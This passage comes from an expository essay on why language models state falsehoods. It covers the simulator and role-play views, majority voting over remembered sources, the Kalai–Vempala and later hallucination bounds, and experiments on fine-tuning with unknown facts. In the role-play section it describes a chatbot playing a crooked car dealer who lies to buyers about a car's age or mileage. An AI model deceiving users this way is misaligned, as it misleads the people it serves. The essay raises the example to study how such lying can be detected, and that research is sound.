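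The model did worse in a later experiment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on each planet. A model that had worked out Newton's law of gravitation should have learned to predict these forces quickly. Instead, the transformer produced a nonsensical law, and a different one for different samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) still treats the cause as an open question, and notes that the model had trained on as many as 20 billion tokens.

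*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles these results by proposing that a model learns the structure of the world only as far as predicting its data requires. To predict random games, a model must track the whole board, while expert games cover only a small part of the possible positions. Ordinary writing is more like expert games because it covers what people found worth describing, so models trained on it should, according to the book, learn incomplete and partly inconsistent representations of the world. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds that a model trained on text learns people's compressed picture of the world, not the world itself.

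I think the Othello work refutes the claim that next-token training can only produce memorised patterns. It is much weaker evidence about truthfulness, because every move in the training games was legal, so the games contained nothing like a false statement. Separate experiments are needed to study training on text that contradicts itself.

### Which speaker answers

A model that can predict many writers can also write like any of them, so whether its answer is true depends partly on who it is writing as. *Simulators*, a pseudonymous essay by Janus (2022), compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern rocks and people, without sharing the people's goals. Similarly, one set of weights can continue a text by a careful scientist or by a conspiracy theorist. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

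On this account, training optimises a base model to be realistic rather than to answer questions. According to Janus, being realistic "means predicting humans faithfully even when they are likely to be wrong". The model may follow a question with a true answer, a joke or another question, depending on what kind of document the question seems to belong to. Janus quotes a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a super-smart version of itself and then got the correct answer straight away.

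TruthfulQA offers better evidence than that anecdote. The largest GPT-3's share of true answers rose from 20% to 58% when the prompt encouraged truthfulness, with no change to its weights. Some of the increase may have come from declining to answer, but a single score still can't measure how truthful a base model is.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. In the simplest kind of chatbot, a hidden text describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the base model continues it. The model doesn't have to settle on one exact character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and later gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, it may name a different object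 that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start. (A system that first writes its choice in hidden notes would avoid this, as they point out.)

They conclude that a base model has no true voice of its own and that it is "role-play all the way down". They still distinguish three ways in which a chatbot can produce a falsehood, and suggest how to tell them apart:

- It may be making things up. Regenerating the answer then gives many different replies, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.
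- It may be playing an honest character with wrong information. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France as world champions, because a well-informed person in 2018 would have done so.
- It may be playing a deceiver. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer might lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Its answers may be stable within each conversation, but someone who plays both buyers can catch it out.

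These tests are useful because they need no access to the network's internals, but they don't always show why a model gives a false answer. A model that keeps giving the superstitious answer about the mirror might have no better information, or it might be imitating a writer who believes the superstition. Distinguishing these cases requires probing the model's activations.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and warn that reinforcement learning may make it harder to distinguish the simulator from its characters. Janus likewise relied on the fact that next-token training never scores a model's own output, but reinforcement learning does. A current assistant usually speaks as the character that post-training has made most likely, so its truthfulness depends on what that training rewarded.

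### A vote over remembered sources

In 2024, Owain Evans, one of the creators of TruthfulQA, suggested how such an assistant could get facts right without checking them. His explanation is explicitly speculative and applies to answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. He thinks the model recalls many relevant passages from its training text and combines them in something like a vote. Passages count for more if they fit the question closely and if they resemble sources that led to truthful answers during fine-tuning. Evans therefore finds the parrot comparison unhelpful, because it suggests copying one person.

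A vote can be far more accurate than the voters. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five independent sources are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

More sources help further, but only if each is right more often than not:

| Independent sources | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
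| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column describes a popular misconception, where adding more sources makes the result worse because the errors agree. If instead 40% of sources give the right year for an event and the rest scatter over ten wrong years, the right year will almost certainly get the most votes.

The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, and sources on the internet often aren't. If 51 of the 101 sources copied their answer from the same page, that page's answer is always the majority answer, and the accuracy falls from 98% back to 60%.

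Giving more weight to reliable sources can produce the right answer when most sources are wrong. If four forum posts are each right 40% of the time and one textbook is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of the five is right only 49% of the time. Counting the textbook for more than the four posts together raises that to 90%. This is probably the most important part of Evans's account, because it explains how a model could reject a belief that most of its sources repeat. The developers' judgement of which answers are truthful also affects the weights, so errors in that judgement can carry over to questions nobody checked.

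Next-token training alone doesn't make a model choose the majority answer. As in the 70/30 example, a base model fitted to the 101 sources matches their split, so a sampled answer is right only about 60% of the time. Reaching 98% requires choosing the most likely answer, either through greedy decoding or because post-training has concentrated the probability on it.

Evans argues that the voting picture is incomplete. Models can answer elementary maths questions that appear nowhere in their training text, so they must do some reasoning internally. This reasoning was limited in 2024, when GPT-4 struggled to say which of two people was born first if the years were close and it didn't write out its reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the steps are more likely to determine the answer, although the model sometimes doesn't follow them.

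Evans accepts that voting is mostly "garbage in, garbage out" and that models do worse on subjects where nearly all human answers are poor. This fits Yiu and colleagues' comparison of models to libraries. The two views differ on questions where writers disagree, since a weighted vote can be right more often than most of the people who wrote the text. Voting helps little with a fact that only one source mentions.

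## The view that some errors are unavoidable even when all training text is true

Some birthdays appear only in a single obituary, and most people's birthdays appear nowhere in the training text, so a model has at most one remembered source to count in a vote. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that fits its training text well will still write falsehoods about such facts, even when every sentence in that text is true. The rate depends on how many facts appear only once.

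The argument applies to "arbitrary" facts, which can't be inferred from the rest of the text. The inequality 572 < 120523 is systematic instead, because a model can learn the rule from other numbers and apply it to a pair nobody has written down. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that makes up whole sentences about strangers' lunches will almost always write something false.

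### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that each state someone's birthday. Of these, 800 state the birthdays of 80 famous people, ten times each. Each of the other 200 is the only sentence that states that person's birthday.

How likely is it that the next birthday sentence from the same source states a fact that is not among the thousand? Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but there is a simple way to estimate it. Take one of the 1,000 sentences out at random and look for its fact in the other 999. The fact will be missing only if the sentence was one of the 200 one-offs, which has a probability of 20%. The next sentence comes from the same source, so its chance of being new should be about the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

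missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of sentences)

The denominator counts sentences, not distinct facts. Here 200 of the 280 distinct birthdays (71%) are one-offs, but the estimate is still 20%.

Next-token training pushes the model to match the frequencies in its source, so about 20% of the birthday sentences it writes should be about new people. The model has no information about their birthdays, so it gets the date right about once in 365 tries. About 19.9% of its birthday sentences (0.2 × 364/365) will therefore be false.

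This would be true even if the model had memorised all 280 birthdays perfectly. The errors concern people who don't appear in the training text, and the facts that appear only once just help to estimate how often such people come up. The model could avoid the errors by repeating only sentences from its training text, but it would then give every new sentence a probability of zero. Since the loss is −log p, its loss would be infinite on the first new sentence.

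### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala's theorem turns this reasoning into a guarantee. With n training documents, R false statements for every true one, and a chance α that the guarantee fails:

hallucination rate ≥ one-off rate − miscalibration − 3/(αR) − √(6 ln(6/α)/n)

Calibration here concerns whole statements rather than tokens. All the statements to which the model gives the same probability form a group. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability in the source as in the model's output. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to make these totals match.

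The proof first shows that a calibrated model writes new statements about as often as its source does. A calibrated model may give the same probability to a group of seen and unseen statements, as long as the group's total probability is right. But unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, so grouping them this way can't move much probability away from the unseen ones. Kalai and Vempala then assume that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since true statements are rare, nearly all the probability on unseen statements falls on false ones.

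The last two terms can be large. At 99% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.2 for 1,000 sentences, which cancels the whole estimate of 200/1,000. For a million sentences it is 0.006. For birthdays, the term with R is 0.82 however long the text is, because each person has only 364 wrong dates. So the birthday example illustrates the reasoning but isn't covered by the guarantee. The theorem works better for facts like what someone ate for lunch, because a person, a dish, a place and a day can combine in a huge number of false ways.

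The bound cannot be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala show this with a program that, in the birthday example, would repeat a random memorised fact 80% of the time and pick at random from all unseen statements the other 20%. The program would be useless as a language model, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated and wrong at most about 20% of the time.

The theory doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, but a published article usually appears many times, on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically unavoidable, and suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store all the real ones.

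### Writing is harder than judging

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper with the Adam Kalai birthday example, proves a more general result. It compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, they draw a text from the training source, which contains only valid texts. If it lands tails, they pick one of the errors at random. The is-it-valid problem is to tell which happened. Any language model can serve as a judge without more training: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

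err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- err_iiv is the share of the coin-flip texts that the model misjudges. Blind guessing gives one half, which is why the factor of two makes sense: a model that can't judge at all will write almost nothing but errors.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
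- δ is the calibration gap. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The gap is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often the source does.

A similar inequality holds for answers to questions, with |V| as the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| as the smallest number of errors. Suppose 80% of questions are about people whose birthdays the model knows, and 20% are about people it has never read about. The source always gives the right date, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, so each question has two valid answers and 364 errors. Three models that differ only in how they treat unknown people get these results:

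| Answer about unknown people | err_iiv | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random date | 0.100 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| "I don't know" | 0.100 | 0.200 | none | 0 |
| Always 1 January | 0.100 | 0.199 | none | 0.199 |

For the model that picks a random date, the guaranteed minimum error rate is very close to the actual rate. The model that abstains makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because the model's output no longer matches the source, which never contains "I don't know". The last row shows that poor calibration removes the guarantee of errors but doesn't prevent them.

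The proof splits the texts by whether the model gives them a probability above 1/|E|. The model misclassifies every error above this threshold. Each of these errors has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the coin-flip test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as high. Below the threshold, the model misclassifies the valid texts. The probability that the source produces a text from below the threshold is exactly twice these texts' share of the coin-flip test. The model produces texts from this region with at least that probability minus δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

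Next-token training should make δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling so that the total is still one. They show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor is exactly δ in size when the factor is one. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so δ will be zero when training reaches a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make the change.

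The theorem also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it uses only "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong half the time, however often the training text repeats the correct versions. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and its output was 2 or 3. They attribute the error to the model receiving text as tokens rather than individual letters.

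For arbitrary facts, the new method gives roughly the old result, that the error rate is at least the one-off rate minus small terms. For birthdays, the term that was 0.82 in the older bound is now 2/364, or about 0.005. The result also holds if the training text contains many honest statements of ignorance. If half the people asked about a stranger's birthday reply "I don't know" and the other half know the date and give it, a calibrated model will abstain half the time and make up a date the other half.

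### Ways out

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their title as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorems are about base models that match their training text, but developers change these models in post-training, and a model can also look facts up. GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in post-training, as did the models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. The evidence for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce. Assistants still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

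A model that has failed to learn a fact does not necessarily abstain. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a method that limits how much any single passage can affect the weights. The models wrote false statements in place of the rare facts they had failed to learn.

The theorems also use "true" in a narrow sense, counting a statement as true if the source could produce it and false otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination, and an error that Wikipedia repeats counts as a fact. The theorems therefore can't predict that a model will repeat a misconception from its training text, such as that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They explain different errors from the imitative falsehoods that Lin and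 colleagues measured, so the two explanations are compatible.

Users' questions may also differ from the training text. The 20% rate applies if users ask about people the model hasn't seen as often as the source mentions new people. Users who ask only about celebrities will see fewer errors, and those who ask about their neighbours will see more.

### Saying anything new

The model that always answers "1 January" suggests that a model can't avoid errors just by giving up calibration, and Das and Srivastava (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Innovation*. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text, and they show that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate in this framework, because all its training text is true.

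In the proof, K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are, so any unseen statement the model writes has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With a million possible truths and a billion unseen statements, that limit is one in a thousand. For the same numbers, another theorem in the paper implies that, with 99% probability, at least 90% of the model's new output is false. More training text doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements and few of those that remain are true.

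The argument that some errors are unavoidable depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it rules out learning a rule and applying it to a new case. For instance, a model that has learned how to compare numbers can write a correct inequality between two numbers nobody has compared before, which is a new statement but not a hallucination.

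Das and Srivastava tested how well the link holds when the assumptions fail. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each new sentence could be a review. The share of sentences that were new closely tracked the share the judges rejected. This is weak evidence about modern systems, because these small models can't reason and the judges rated whether a sentence looked like a review, not whether it was true.

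Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions also make discovery practically impossible. A discovery is a true statement outside the training text, and under these assumptions the model is no more likely to produce one than to guess a stranger's birthday. Recent AI-generated proofs show that this conclusion is wrong for mathematics.

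Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume that some unseen statements form a frontier of plausible conjectures. If each conjecture a model proposes has a 10% chance of being true, the model will on average make one discovery for every nine hallucinations on the frontier. At 50%, it will make equal numbers of each. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more one-off facts led to more discoveries in both fields. The prevalence of one-off facts, which predicts false birthdays, can thus also predict useful guesses if the field has enough structure to make some guesses better than others.

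### Testing the link with one-off facts

Outsiders can't easily check the bound on a commercial model because they don't have its training text and can't count the facts that appear in it only once. Miao and Kearns (2025) instead made their own training sets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and varied how often each fact appeared.

Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The relationship varied with the kind of model and data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of change rather than to exact rates.

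They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training set many times. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

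The result did not hold for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more. Repeating examples early reduced hallucinations, but only by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect. So there is decent evidence that one-off facts lead to hallucination in small models, but much weaker evidence that repeating examples is a good remedy.

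Miao and Kearns think that where the remedy works, it does so because the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts and writes them more often, which leaves less room for doubtful ones. The drawback is that the model then says fewer different things, which is a way any model can reduce its errors.

### Valid but narrow

Theorists have also studied whether a learner could stop making errors altogether if it didn't have to match the frequencies in its source. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates, where a language is any infinite set of strings. It then reveals the language's strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a new string from the same language, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right.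 The learner wins if it makes no more errors after some finite point.

In the 1960s Mark Gold showed that a learner given only valid strings from an unknown language can't, in general, work out which language it is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can still learn to produce valid strings whenever the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length, and the adversary has so far shown only even-length strings. The learner can't be sure which language it is seeing, but it can produce another even-length string, because that is valid in both.

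*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the general method. After n examples, the learner keeps only the candidate languages that contain all of them. It arranges some of these in a chain, each contained in the one before, and produces a string from the smallest language in the chain that is among the first n candidates on the list. From some point on, the true language is always in the chain. Any later language in the chain is contained in the true language, so its strings are valid.

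This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound because the learner doesn't have to be calibrated. It may produce only even strings forever, when half the strings in the source are odd. Errors are unavoidable in their theorem because the learner must match the source, and learning from correct examples alone does not always force them.

The result doesn't apply to birthdays, though. With infinitely many people and 365 possible dates for each, the possible assignments of birthdays can't be put in a numbered list. Each time the learner guesses a new person's birthday, an adversary can reveal a different date. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that for some uncountable collections, an adversary can prevent a learner from ever producing a correct string.

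Even when the learner succeeds, it may do so by retreating to an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this in their own method and asked whether it was necessary. The answer depends on how much of the language the learner has to cover:

- To cover all of it without errors is impossible for most collections of languages, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed for a broad class of models that includes next-token predictors.
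- To cover a positive share is possible, according to Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*. They later raised the guaranteed share to one half for every countable list. This is the best possible, because the adversary may reveal the other half itself.
- To cover every large region of the language is not always possible. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, found collections for which every learner that stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. A good average can hide such gaps. If someone deletes k + 1 whole numbers in a row starting at each power 2ᵏ, the gaps grow without limit, yet the share of numbers deleted tends to zero.

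Kalavasis and colleagues also showed how to avoid their own impossibility result. If the learner sees strings labelled as wrong as well as correct ones, it can cover the whole language without errors, for every countable list. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide these labels. This is a good theoretical reason to think that correction can achieve what correct examples alone can't. But all these results describe what happens eventually, with unlimited examples, so they don't show how much feedback a real model needs.

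### Do errors multiply?

A different argument for unavoidable errors starts from the fact that models write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text off course. The chance that a text of n tokens contains no such mistake is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
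| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this argument to claim that models of this kind can't be made reliable. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token and that a mistake can never be repaired. A model can correct a wrong step in a calculation two lines later. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that blows up in finite time. Such a long argument is hard to reconcile with a fixed rate of irreparable mistakes, although these models learn from more than imitation.

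Researchers who train robots by imitation describe this worry more carefully. A car that learns from human drivers may drift slightly towards the kerb. The human drivers were never in that position, so the car has no example to follow and drifts further. In the worst case, the expected total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reply to this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They show that when training uses the logarithmic loss, as next-token training does, a model can reach a given quality without needing more examples as the examples get longer. The result assumes that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the expert exactly, that the family of possible models isn't too complex, and that the total score for a task stays within a fixed range.

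The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If a model's average loss on a text exceeds the lowest possible value by D, a standard inequality shows that its probability of producing an erroneous text can exceed its source's by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, this limit is 10 percentage points, whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. Keeping D that low over a longer text requires a better fit at each token, but a longer text also gives training more chances to correct a rule that the model applies throughout.

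Kalai and Vempala also reject token-by-token writing as a statistical cause of hallucination, because any distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues add that people also speak one word at a time. Writing token by token can still lead a real model into error, because the model does limited computation per token. It may begin a sentence that it can't find a true ending for, such as one that needs a date the model hasn't yet worked out.

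Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee is also relative to whoever wrote the examples, so a model that meets it can still copy their mistakes.

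## The view that truthfulness has to be taught by testing, not by example

Even flawless example answers can teach a model to make things up, because the people who write them know things that the model doesn't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a lecture on 19 April 2023, available in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained the argument step by step in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

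Schulman's example, as The Decoder reports it, is a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the example answer "Solo". If the model already has this fact from next-token training, copying the answer teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, copying the answer teaches it to produce a film title without any basis for one. The example is true either way, and its writer can't tell which lesson the model will learn. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already traced the problem to demonstrators who may know more than the model. Copied refusals cause the opposite problem:

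| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The writer gives the answer | Learns to use its knowledge | Learns to make up an answer |
| The writer says "I don't know" | Learns to hide its knowledge | Learns to abstain |

Suppose the people writing the training examples know the answers to 80% of the questions and admit ignorance on the rest, and that the gaps in their knowledge are unrelated to the model's. A model that fits these examples as well as possible will decline 20% of the time, whether or not it has learned the answer. It will decline a fifth of the questions it could answer and make up answers to four-fifths of those it couldn't. In reality the gaps overlap, since obscure questions are hard for everyone, but the model still learns to decline based on what the writers know rather than what it has learned.

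Goldberg concludes that reinforcement learning is necessary for questions that the model has to answer from memory. The argument doesn't apply to summarising a document, where the facts are in the prompt, or to writing a story. When the model has to answer from memory, made-up answers are mostly wrong and score badly, so in the long run it should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Scoring also shows the learner which answers are wrong, which examples never do. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this kind of feedback makes a large difference in their language game.

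Schulman gives examples a larger role. They can teach a model how to express uncertainty, admit a mistake or challenge a false premise, and reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. This works only if the model has some internal signal of whether it knows the answer, and Schulman thought that models could already estimate whether they knew the answers to simple questions.

The argument shows that the training signal has to depend on what the model knows. This doesn't strictly require reinforcement learning, because developers could also test the model and then write examples that match the results.

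### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a mathematical version in which the imitator can't see what the expert saw. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows the location θ always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choice a and of what was in the box, but the records leave out θ. Every choice in them leads to a prize, so the model learns that

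P(prize | a) = 1

This is correct as a prediction about the expert. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks each box with probability ½, as the expert did overall. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although it will find a frog half the time. The model has treated its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. To avoid the error, it has to treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about θ:

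P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½, summing over both locations

The same thing can happen with text. A date of birth in an obituary is good evidence about the person, because the writer probably looked it up. If a model makes up a date, it predicts the following text as though an obituary writer had supplied that date. Ortega and colleagues show that more data and a more flexible model don't remove this bias. Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly.

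They also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the expert usually plays the best one. A model that treated its own plays as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these, it played the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds and never tried the best one. When the model treated its plays as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate how an early guess can reinforce itself.

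The effect is small if the context reveals what the expert knew. Otherwise, the paper's remedy is to let the model act, ask the expert what they would have done at that point, and penalise the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. This requires an expert who can be consulted, since recorded examples don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistake. The method is still imitation, and the model's first choice is still a guess, because the expert in this game never declines to open a box. I think the paper explains well why a model stands by something it has made up, but preventing the original guess requires some reward for not guessing.

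### Copying a stronger model

In 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman predicted that this would teach the smaller models to hallucinate more often, because they know less than ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way, on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

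Scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, gave a different picture:

| Training after the base model | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The varied conversations lowered factual accuracy but greatly changed the style. GPT-4 judged 98% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57% and the same share as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT used a list, the model did too in 81% of cases, up from 13%. When asked about two reinforcement learning methods, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

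This is good evidence that copying can improve style without improving accuracy, and that raters without expertise may not notice. It is weaker evidence for Schulman's explanation. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the conversations differ so much in format from the test questions. The bottom row also counts against a simple version of the argument, since training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs from a better-informed model raised accuracy. But the test only counts correct answers, so it can't show whether the model also learned to guess more.

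### Facts the model didn't know

A more direct test has to establish what the model knows before fine-tuning it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked it each question with ten sets of example questions, recording one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set. A fact counted as unknown if no answer was right, and as highly known if the greedy answer was always right. They then fine-tuned the base model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

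The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. The harm came when the researchers kept training for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned everything in the training set:

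| Training examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it had always answered correctly. Across all the training sets, a linear formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

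accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples learned and known) − 8.3 × (share learned and unknown)

The pattern also held for types of questions not in the training set, with smaller effects of +3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis, as Schulman's argument predicts.

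*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found the same effect. When the smallest Qwen model was fine-tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% as it learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

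But Kaplan and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their explanation, when the model learns that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the change in its weights also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. They taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names that resembled real cities, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown answers teaches a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do equal harm. With a million facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts and four kinds of names, the drop grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal vectors for the names became more like those for real cities.

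I think this explains most of the lost accuracy, although a model could also learn to guess only about things that look like cities. But it doesn't refute Schulman's main claim, which is mostly about questions the model could never answer. In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. The training examples also never included "I don't know", so the experiments couldn't show whether a model was learning when to abstain.

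Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference while still training on examples. They added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, which had learned only the question format. The penalty cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4, with no loss in answer quality.

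Gekhman and colleagues also tried matching the training examples to the model's own knowledge. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". At the best point of training, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

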